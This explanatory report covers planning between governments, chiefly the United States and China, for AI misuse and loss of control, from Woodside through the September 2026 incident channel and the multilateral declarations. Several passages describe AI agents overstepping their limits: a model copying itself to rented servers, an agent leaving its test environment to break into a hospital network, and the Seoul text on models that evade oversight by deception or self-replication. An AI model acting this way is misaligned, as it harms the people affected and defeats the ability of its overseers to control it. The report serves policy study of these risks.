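# Planning between governments for the misuse or loss of control of artificial general intelligence

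## What are governments planning for when they discuss misuse or loss of control of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. No states have agreed on a definition, so none could agree on when it had arrived. But governments have begun to discuss what they would do if someone used a very capable AI system to cause mass harm, or if the people responsible for such a system lost control of it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line of communication between governments for reporting AI incidents. Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control when he met Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

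Very little of this planning depends on AGI in the strict sense. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House used that name in its statement on the September agreement, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". An American document on SI incidents therefore covers systems already on the market and makes no claim about how capable they are. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the more immediate worry is that people may lose the ability to understand and control the best models well before any of them equals a person across the board.

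### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that acts by itself, such as by running code or using websites, to reach a goal. Agents make the subject a diplomatic one because an agent can get into a computer in another country before anyone at the company running it has read its logs. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

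Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by having it write code to attack a power grid. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) comes closest to providing a common vocabulary. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, though the published list of them includes China but not the United States, and the report is not binding. It uses "malicious use" for misuse and "malfunction" for a system's failure to work as its developer or user intended. It reserves "loss of control" for the more serious case in which a system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

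Official definitions of loss of control differ, and experts disagree too. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". It technically covers both a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and acquires resources across the world.

The categories also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include intentional cases, because people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. It also includes gradual cases, in which people cede control bit by bit as AI systems gain economic and governmental influence. An incident channel is of little use in gradual cases because there is no specific event to report, so the cases that governments can plan for together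 are mostly sudden ones.

### What a scenario is for

A scenario is a described course of events that officials use to test what they would do. It turns a general worry into specific questions they can answer. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. If this happened today, who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what legal power would it need to make the cloud company shut the machines down?

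Their subject is planning inside one country, with Britain as the main example. Planning between countries must also consider whether the other government would notice the crisis first, believe what it heard, and hold off acting while somebody investigated. A small pilot gives some reason to think this international side matters. Mengesha and colleagues rated capabilities a government would need across a range of AI crises, and joint international action came near the top under almost every planning strategy they tried. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say the ranking is tentative.

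A scenario that a government writes for its own use can look quite unlike one it could put on the table. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a US-led effort to build AGI might run safely, calls for crisis plans about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which was the general American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The crises on its list include:

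- the project pauses its training because catastrophe looks imminent;
- compelling evidence emerges that China has reached AGI first, or is about to;
- a well-resourced state steals the model's weights (the trained parameters, in effect the model itself);
- a group inside the project attempts a coup.

American diplomats would be unlikely to give Beijing the plan for the "Chinese AGI" case, so a scenario for joint use more or less has to be one in which either country could be the victim. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments can exchange scenarios without running into secrecy rules, because scenarios describe threats and contain no intelligence. But they have allies in mind, and rivals have more to hide from each other.

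Companies hold much of the information that governments could use to plan. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method to AI. The method is used to find accidents that could arise from interactions among the parts of a system and the people running it. Developers who used it would produce a list of "loss scenarios", which governments could use to write response plans or design tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis step by step.

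The choice of scenarios matters a good deal because it shapes the capabilities governments build. Of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, 12 concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism. Britain kept an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, then faced Covid-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. Two governments that rehearse only for terrorists using chatbots will likewise end up with a procedure for only that threat.

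### Triggers and protocols

To turn a scenario into an obligation to act, governments need to agree on a trigger and a protocol. The trigger is the fact or event that obliges one of them to act, for instance by warning the other. The protocol is the sequence of steps they follow once the trigger is met. Policy specialists call this combination an if-then commitment. AI developers have voluntarily made such commitments, promising certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, but according to Mengesha and colleagues the idea was originally meant for states.

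A scenario, a trigger and a protocol are of little use without one another. Officials who have a protocol but no scenario can call each other but won't know what to say. If they have a scenario but no trigger, they can argue about whether to act until it is too late. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action altogether. They concede that their own method does not supply triggers.

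A trigger that nobody has tested on a scenario may also never fire. For example, two governments might agree that each will warn the other once a company confirms that its agent has broken into a foreign network. If the company doesn't know about the break-in, the warning would never be sent, and the governments might not notice this gap until someone proposes that scenario.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and confidence-building

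Track I is official talks between governments, such as the meetings between Trump and Xi and the exchanges between their ministers. Track II is unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Awkward cases are easier to discuss in Track II because a former official can say "suppose our side did this" without committing anyone. But the participants can't promise anything, and the results matter only if serving officials act on them.

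Much of what either track can realistically produce is confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as notification or exchange of information, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting arms or technology. For example, a country may tell a rival about a missile test beforehand so that the rival is less likely to take it for an attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue on AI could serve this purpose, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He also thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. An incident channel fits within that limit. Neither country has to slow down, hand over a model or admit inspectors to use one, which is presumably why two governments in a race could agree to it.

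### The four things a scenario must fix

A usable scenario specifies what caused the event, what harm has occurred or may occur, whose territory and companies it affects, and how certain the facts must be before anyone acts.

The cause of an incident may be a person, a fault or the system's own conduct. A fault might be a test environment that an engineer mistakenly left connected to the internet. The system's conduct is the cause if, for example, an agent breaks into a machine to get closer to its goal, even if everything is running as its builders left it. Speaking to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution made a simpler division, separating deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

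Two bins are easy to remember, but they run together questions that Mengesha and colleagues keep apart in their cyber scenarios. One is whether somebody aimed at the outcome. Another is whether a human approved the decisive step or the system took it alone. An attacker who launches an agent and then loses track of it has a place in their scheme, and would be awkward to file under Sisson's. (Their loss-of-control scenarios, a little oddly, do not vary intent at all.)

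The severity of the harm determines whether governments contact each other and which officials do so. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects Washington and Beijing to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage. Sisson wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command and control or similarly important infrastructure. Harm that has not yet happened is harder to classify. A model that has copied itself to unknown servers may not have hurt anyone yet, but waiting until it does defeats the purpose of a warning. It is also unclear which kinds of damage governments should discuss through the channel. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments carried by The Straits Times whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

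Territory and companies come next because the evidence and the power to stop the event are rarely in one place. The developer may be in one country, its customer in another, the rented computers in a third and the victim in a fourth. Mengesha and colleagues observe that computing power is easier to cut off in the country where the computers are. Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has happened. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Open-weight models make these problems worse. Their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models and nobody can recall them, and there may be no company that knows what a given copy is doing.

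Governments also have to decide how certain they must be before warning each other. Requiring proof will delay warnings, because attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused an event and whether anyone intended it, takes time. Accepting suspicion will produce a great many warnings, most of them about ordinary criminals. Between rivals, the government under suspicion also has to prove that it is not attacking deliberately. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other of this if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

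### An invented case: the hospital

A company in country A builds an AI agent and gives it a legitimate task. The agent enters a hospital network in country B without the company noticing. Security staff in B see an intruder from addresses in A moving through the hospital's systems, and it looks like an attack.

The case is invented but not far-fetched. Chan's own example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. What makes it useful is that one changed fact about the cause gives it a different name, while the view from B stays the same:

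- An engineer left the agent's test environment open to the internet. That is an accident, and the company can end it by switching the agent off once somebody tells it.
- The environment had no such hole, and the agent found a way out because the hospital's computers were useful for its task. Nobody intended harm here either, but the company cannot promise that its other agents are not doing the same.
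- A customer instructed the agent to lock the patient records and demand money. That is misuse, and A's police have someone to arrest.
- The customer is A's intelligence service. That is a hostile act by a state, and the government that B would ring for an explanation is the attacker.

B cannot determine any of this from its own logs. A company in A holds most of the evidence and has not examined it. In both the first case and the last, A's government would probably tell B that the agent malfunctioned and that nobody ordered what it did. B has to decide how much to trust that answer while the hospital is trying to treat patients.

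Whether the hospital case counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The agent's makers cannot direct it while they don't know about it, but they could stop it soon after finding out, so Bengio and colleagues would call it a malfunction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) limits the term to events that pose a catastrophic or existential risk, and an incident at one hospital falls far short of that. The case would qualify only if the agent copied itself to untraceable servers, so that switching off the original no longer stopped it. But a malfunction is enough to start a crisis between two states, and B may well have responded to the "attack" long before anyone establishes whether the agent has done this.

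## Which cases have the United States and China raised in official talks?

There is no public sign that either government has raised anything as specific as the hospital case with the other. Most of the cases on record from three years of talks are only a phrase long, such as "non-state actors" or "serious incidents", and officials have rarely explained what they meant.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Both governments published texts about the September 2026 agreement, so their accounts can be compared. The sources for the November meeting are a television interview with an American cabinet member and a Chinese news agency's summary, and the two do not match. Much of the information about the 2023 and 2024 meetings comes from what participants told a newspaper in 2026.

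### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had appeared serious about wanting a channel between the two capitals for AI emergencies, and that they had authorised a diplomatic effort to begin in 2024. The newspaper did not mention any particular emergency that either side wanted the channel for.

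Four people who attended the Geneva talks in May 2024 told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and raised its concern about runaway AI, which is roughly the case of a system that escapes its makers' control. The Chinese delegates dismissed this as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The attendees' recollections include nothing about which side would have warned the other if such a system had appeared.

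Two former American officials give different explanations. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the danger really did seem remote to Beijing. He says Chinese companies were focused more on applying AI in particular industries than on reaching AGI, so talk of loss of control struck them as abstract. He also mentions Chinese suspicion of American motives. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks, and says Chinese technologists watch American AI closely.

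If Sullivan is right, the case should be easier to discuss again as models become more capable. But if Remler is right, the Chinese delegates may have understood the case well enough and preferred to talk about chips, and they could do so again. Both men are American, though, and they were speaking in 2026, after the subject had become popular again in Washington.

In Lima in November 2024, the two governments reached an agreement about the use of AI in nuclear command. The Los Angeles Times summarises it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI policy newsletter aisafetychina, describes it more narrowly, as an agreement on the importance of maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Under the narrower description, a military could use AI to sort radar data or flag a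 possible missile launch if the decision to fire stayed with its president. A ban on AI in nuclear command would prohibit this.

The narrower description is probably better. The newsletter reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants the two countries to build on what he calls their consensus on human control, and that he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The Lima statement seems to rule out letting a machine decide to use a nuclear weapon, but how much a machine may advise the person who decides is still open.

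The Lima accord was also easier to reach than an agreement on runaway AI would be, because each government made a promise about its own forces, which it already controls. Neither has to detect anything, get information from a company or decide whether to believe a rival. For the same reason, the accord contains no trigger for action and no protocol, and it would not help an official deal with an incident.

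### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan says the incoming Trump administration was not particularly interested when he urged it to continue the dialogue. According to aisafetychina, the two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risks until the May 2026 summit.

The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it withheld from the public because of its abilities. People across the industry and in government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China in May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not yet decided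 what form it should take.

The subject revived mainly because of fear that people might misuse a model that was working properly. Runaway AI, the American concern at Geneva, was a smaller factor. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that even then almost no US policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

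After Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. It gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminal gangs.

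This is the clearest statement of a misuse case by an American official, and it has an obvious appeal for both rivals because neither is the suspect. But Bessent addressed only prevention, not what either government would do once such a group had the model, and "protocols" was his own word for talks that had not started. Chinese officials may also have heard a proposal about the spread of powerful models as a complaint about Chinese companies. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, which means reproducing their abilities cheaply, and of removing the safeguards. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

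The Chinese government named no case of its own at this stage. Before the summit, Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and compared the task to testing a vehicle's brakes before driving away, but the comparison did not point to a specific case.

Chinese specialists were far more specific. Around the time of the visit:

- Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system in the other as a deliberate attack. She suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.
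- Sun listed loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes as cross-border risks that the two governments could assess together.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted crisis communication and early warning for a short list of dangers, among them cyberattacks and loss of control in autonomous systems. She added that China would not accept being folded into a framework that the United States had defined alone.
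- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

None of them spoke for the government, as aisafetychina points out, but their essays make it harder to believe that anyone in Beijing's policy community still saw loss of control as a purely American concern. Xiao's case is the most interesting for a planner because it shows the hospital problem from a national government's point of view.

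### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took about four months to start. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's state visit to discuss the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models. The meeting would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

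The meeting was part of trade talks between Chinese and American economic teams in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported by 21 September that AI was among the subjects. Three days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry mentioned AI in one sentence of a briefing otherwise about tariffs and trade councils, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 28 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, would lead the AI dialogue as well as the trade talks. It said they had already held the first session of the dialogue and exchanged views on risks and benefits.

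The ministry named no risk. Other accounts give some idea of what the Americans wanted:

- The American side had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents before the summit, according to the Russian-language outlet MixNews' *Китай объявил о восьми договоренностях с США по итогам встречи Си Цзиньпина* (2026), an article on China's list of agreements.
- The economic officials in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.
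- Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for the news site Axios.

Asking a government to warn of threats is very different from asking it to report incidents. Suppose an American company discovers in testing that its unreleased model can break into power grids. There is no incident to report yet, but there may well be a threat. A government that had promised early warning of threats would have to tell its rival what the secret model can do, while one that had promised only to report incidents could wait until the model, or somebody using it, had done something. The two governments settled on a channel for "incidents", and they did not mention early warning in what they published about it.

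The choice of He Lifeng and Bessent also affects which cases are likely to come up. Both are economic officials, so they would naturally discuss banks, companies and chips. Other officials in both governments handle nuclear command and battlefield systems. The Chinese statement after the summit mentions a separate military track, on which the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It does not mention AI in connection with the memorandum. If an AI agent set off an alarm in a military network, both groups of officials could have some claim to the case.

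### The two texts of the September agreement

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he said China's position was the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, but neither leader described a case. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks.

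The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September. China's list of eight points followed on the 26th. Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026) attributes the list to the foreign ministry, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces it in full. The list's passages on AI compare with the American wording reported by Berkowitz and AFP as follows.

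| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | by November | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
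| What to call the technology | the leaders agreed on "super intelligence" or "SI" | not mentioned in any of the eight points |

The sentences are so alike that the two governments very likely worked from a common draft and changed one noun. There is a separate dispute over that noun, but the choice hardly affects what the channel covers.

The dates differ slightly. "By November" could mean that the next exchange would take place before November, while "in November" would allow it as late as the 30th. The Chinese commerce ministry later said "before the end of November", which fits the Chinese version.

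Both texts say the channel is for "incidents" without specifying how serious they must be, and this matters more for planning than the differences in wording. The mechanism that the Americans had reportedly proposed was for serious incidents, and Bessent used the word "serious" again in November. Without that word, the published promise covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as an agent that shuts down a port. No official can have intended that, so the governments have either set the real threshold in an unreleased document or not set one yet. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each country would tell the other.

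"Establish" is another shared word that needs some care. The governments agreed to create a channel. They did not announce that one was working.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent spoke about the dialogue on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

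Bessent's remark about misunderstanding is the closest an American official has come in public to Xiao's case, a malfunction that looks like an attack. But "our two systems" could mean either two AI systems that react to each other or two countries with different forms of government. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), took him to mean misunderstandings between the states, which is probably right. If so, Bessent was describing a danger that any hotline is meant to reduce, and he did not say what kind of event might cause it.

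Testing before release was new in the public description. If the countries exchange methods for finding dangerous abilities in a model, they might gradually come to recognise the same dangers, which would help with later cases. Bessent spoke of methods but did not offer to exchange results.

Xie Feng addressed the same dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, summarises his speech as a call for cooperation and the careful management of differences, and attributes no AI case to him. According to the same report, about seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, still hoped to build a channel with China for notifying risks.

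### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. It was their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC that the two presidents had reached what he called a very important agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he worded the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be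 launched without a human being involved".

These formulas would forbid different things. A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile makes a military decision with no person involved, so the phrase "any military decisions" would forbid it. Bessent's other wording would allow the gun, because its firing is not a major military operation. "Involved" is also not a demanding standard. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine is involved, and an officer who could have stopped the machine but didn't is arguably involved too.

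Which actions count as "major" matters because the American armed forces plan to use more autonomy. Frudd (2026) reports in the Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the US secretary of war announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. A rule limited to "major" actions could still allow such a command.

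Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The agency's Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation in agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence", and lists He Lifeng among the officials present. It reports one agreed result, an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and does not mention AI as part of that plan.

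At least two explanations would reconcile this with Bessent's interview. Xi may have accepted the military point in conversation, and his government may have preferred not to publish it. Or Xi may have said what Xinhua reports, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific one about weapons. China accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons in Lima, which supports the first explanation. But Bessent was presenting the trip's achievements, and the Chinese summary mentions telephone fraud but not an agreement on the conduct of war, which supports the second. The omission does not settle whether the two sides reached an understanding, and for now the American account is the only source for it.

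Trump's remarks do not make clear which cases he and Xi discussed. Frudd reports that Trump told journalists the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His tone, at least, had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. According to a news aggregator's summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into a definition. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

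### The dialogue round due in November

The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the dialogue, which officials planned for the following week. Around 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both governments had confirmed a session for the 27th. Their teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics in several preparatory rounds, some online and some in person. The site did not name the topics, but it described the channel as being for major AI emergencies, a higher threshold than the "incidents" in the September texts.

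No report that the session took place has come to light. If it did, its participants and any results are unknown, as is whether anyone discussed a scenario. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the governments missed their date, because they can meet without announcing it and coverage by early December was thin. It is still slightly surprising, because the Board of Trade, which came out of the same run of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry made that public within a week.

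On 20 November, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, described the dialogue between Bessent and He Lifeng as a channel through which the two countries can notify each other of AI-related threats. It gave no instance of either country having done so. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to discuss the channel at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

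### The cases and their status

The table sorts the five main cases by how far the two governments have pursued them. "Raised by one side" means that an official of one country named the case and no official of the other is on record discussing it. On the public evidence, none of the five belongs under "discussed by both". The September session may have covered several of them, but neither government has disclosed more about its content than "risks and benefits".

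| Case | Official record | Status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent, after the Beijing summit in May 2026, gave the spread of powerful models to such groups as the concern of the coming talks | Raised by one side (United States) | Bessent's public remarks; the Chinese announcement gave no content |
| An escaped system | American delegates raised runaway AI at Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side dismissed it as academic; Xi has since called for AI to stay under human control, without describing a case | Raised by one side (United States) | Participants' recollections in the Los Angeles Times; published reports of Xi's remarks |
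| An automated act mistaken for an attack | Bessent spoke on 10 November 2026 of preventing "a misunderstanding"; the explicit version comes from Xiao, who is not an official | Raised by one side (United States), and only by implication | Prepared remarks; a Chinese scholar's essay |
| AI in nuclear command | The two governments agreed at Lima in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed | A public accord, which aisafetychina and the Los Angeles Times summarise differently |
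| Autonomous military action | Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen to keep people involved in major military action | Agreed, according to the United States only | A television interview; nothing in Xinhua's report |

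## Which cases have wider groups of states discussed?

Larger groups of states have addressed both misuse and loss of control in writing. They came close to defining them in a May 2024 text, which China did not sign. The main texts of 2026 have far more signatories, or more powerful ones, but much less detail. None of them requires one government to warn another.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

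Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in the same month as the Woodside talks. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on a short text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse" of frontier models or from "unintended issues of control". They were most concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic, whether deliberate or unintentional.

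"Issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to an agent nobody can switch off. The signatories set no threshold and left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which is the closest they came to a duty, but each government decides what is appropriate.

Participants discussed particular cases in more detail at the summit's roundtables. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are non-binding records of the discussions. At the roundtable on misuse, which a Canadian minister chaired, participants thought that GPT-4-generation models made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people, including cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models improved and spread.

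Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants found the AI systems of the time fairly easy to control, because they needed a human prompt, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. But participants could not rule out that a later system might threaten humanity's existence. They discussed restricting some frontier development more tightly, or even pausing it, and recognised that neither would work unless governments could stop bad actors from evading the rules. Their assessment that systems were fairly easy to control is now less convincing, because AI agents have since escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

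In its chair's statement, the UK government listed misuse, loss of control and the potential for sudden leaps in what models can do as three pressing dangers. A promise to report incidents would not cover such a leap, because it is a threat but not yet an incident.

### Seoul, May 2024

The next summit, in Seoul, produced three documents, all of which are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, and this is where the cases are. They wrote that a model could pose "severe risks" if it had either of two abilities:

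- It could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

The weapons case covers terrorists and criminals but not states, whose obligations the ministers left to the existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons. In the oversight case the ministers wrote "capability or propensity", so a model that can escape but never tries would count, and so would one that merely tends to try. The phrase "without explicit human approval" separates this case from misuse. If a criminal orders a model to copy itself across the internet, a person has approved the copying, and the case is closer to misuse.

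The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate precautions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the following summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* accurately describes this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, though they had not yet set any.

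Even a finished Seoul threshold would not have worked as a trigger for a warning between governments. It describes a property of a model, which a tester could measure before release, while an incident channel is for reporting events. A model might be able to help a terrorist build a weapon and still be on sale, because its developer has trained it to refuse. Two rival governments would then dispute whether that refusal is an "appropriate" mitigation, and the ministers named nobody to decide. They also did not promise to tell one another when a model crossed the threshold.

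MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China sent representatives to the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements. That same month, Chinese delegates at Geneva dismissed runaway AI as academic. China had accepted "issues of control" at Bletchley six months earlier, so these events do not necessarily show that it refused to take loss of control seriously. It may have objected to the thresholds, the other states involved or something else in the text.

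### Paris and New Delhi

Work on the thresholds seems to have stopped there, and there is no sign that the proposals due before the Paris summit in February 2025 reached it. At the summit, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Business Standard. The signatories stressed a diverse AI industry, human rights and help for developing countries. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul, so the statement lacked the support of the government that had done most to put severe risks on the agenda.

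Nearly everyone returned for the New Delhi summit of February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries below its text, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration does not mention misuse, loss of control or thresholds. Its two paragraphs on security recommend voluntary measures led by industry.

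One sentence in the New Delhi text seems to derive from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks and of actions to address them. In New Delhi, the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This wording refers to "security aspects" instead of risks and omits the actions to address them.

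### The Carolina Principles

Ministers of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, endorsed an American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that all the members, including China and Russia, backed the non-binding text. G20 leaders were due to adopt it formally at their December summit in Florida.

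The principles are mostly about getting inventions to market. The ministers favour faster permits, public procurement that creates early customers, and "regulatory sandboxes", which exempt a supervised trial from some rules. They would reserve new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle, and they want governments to consider the downsides of delaying a technology. In their accompanying statement, G20 (2026), the ministers mention emergency management only as a public service that AI could improve.

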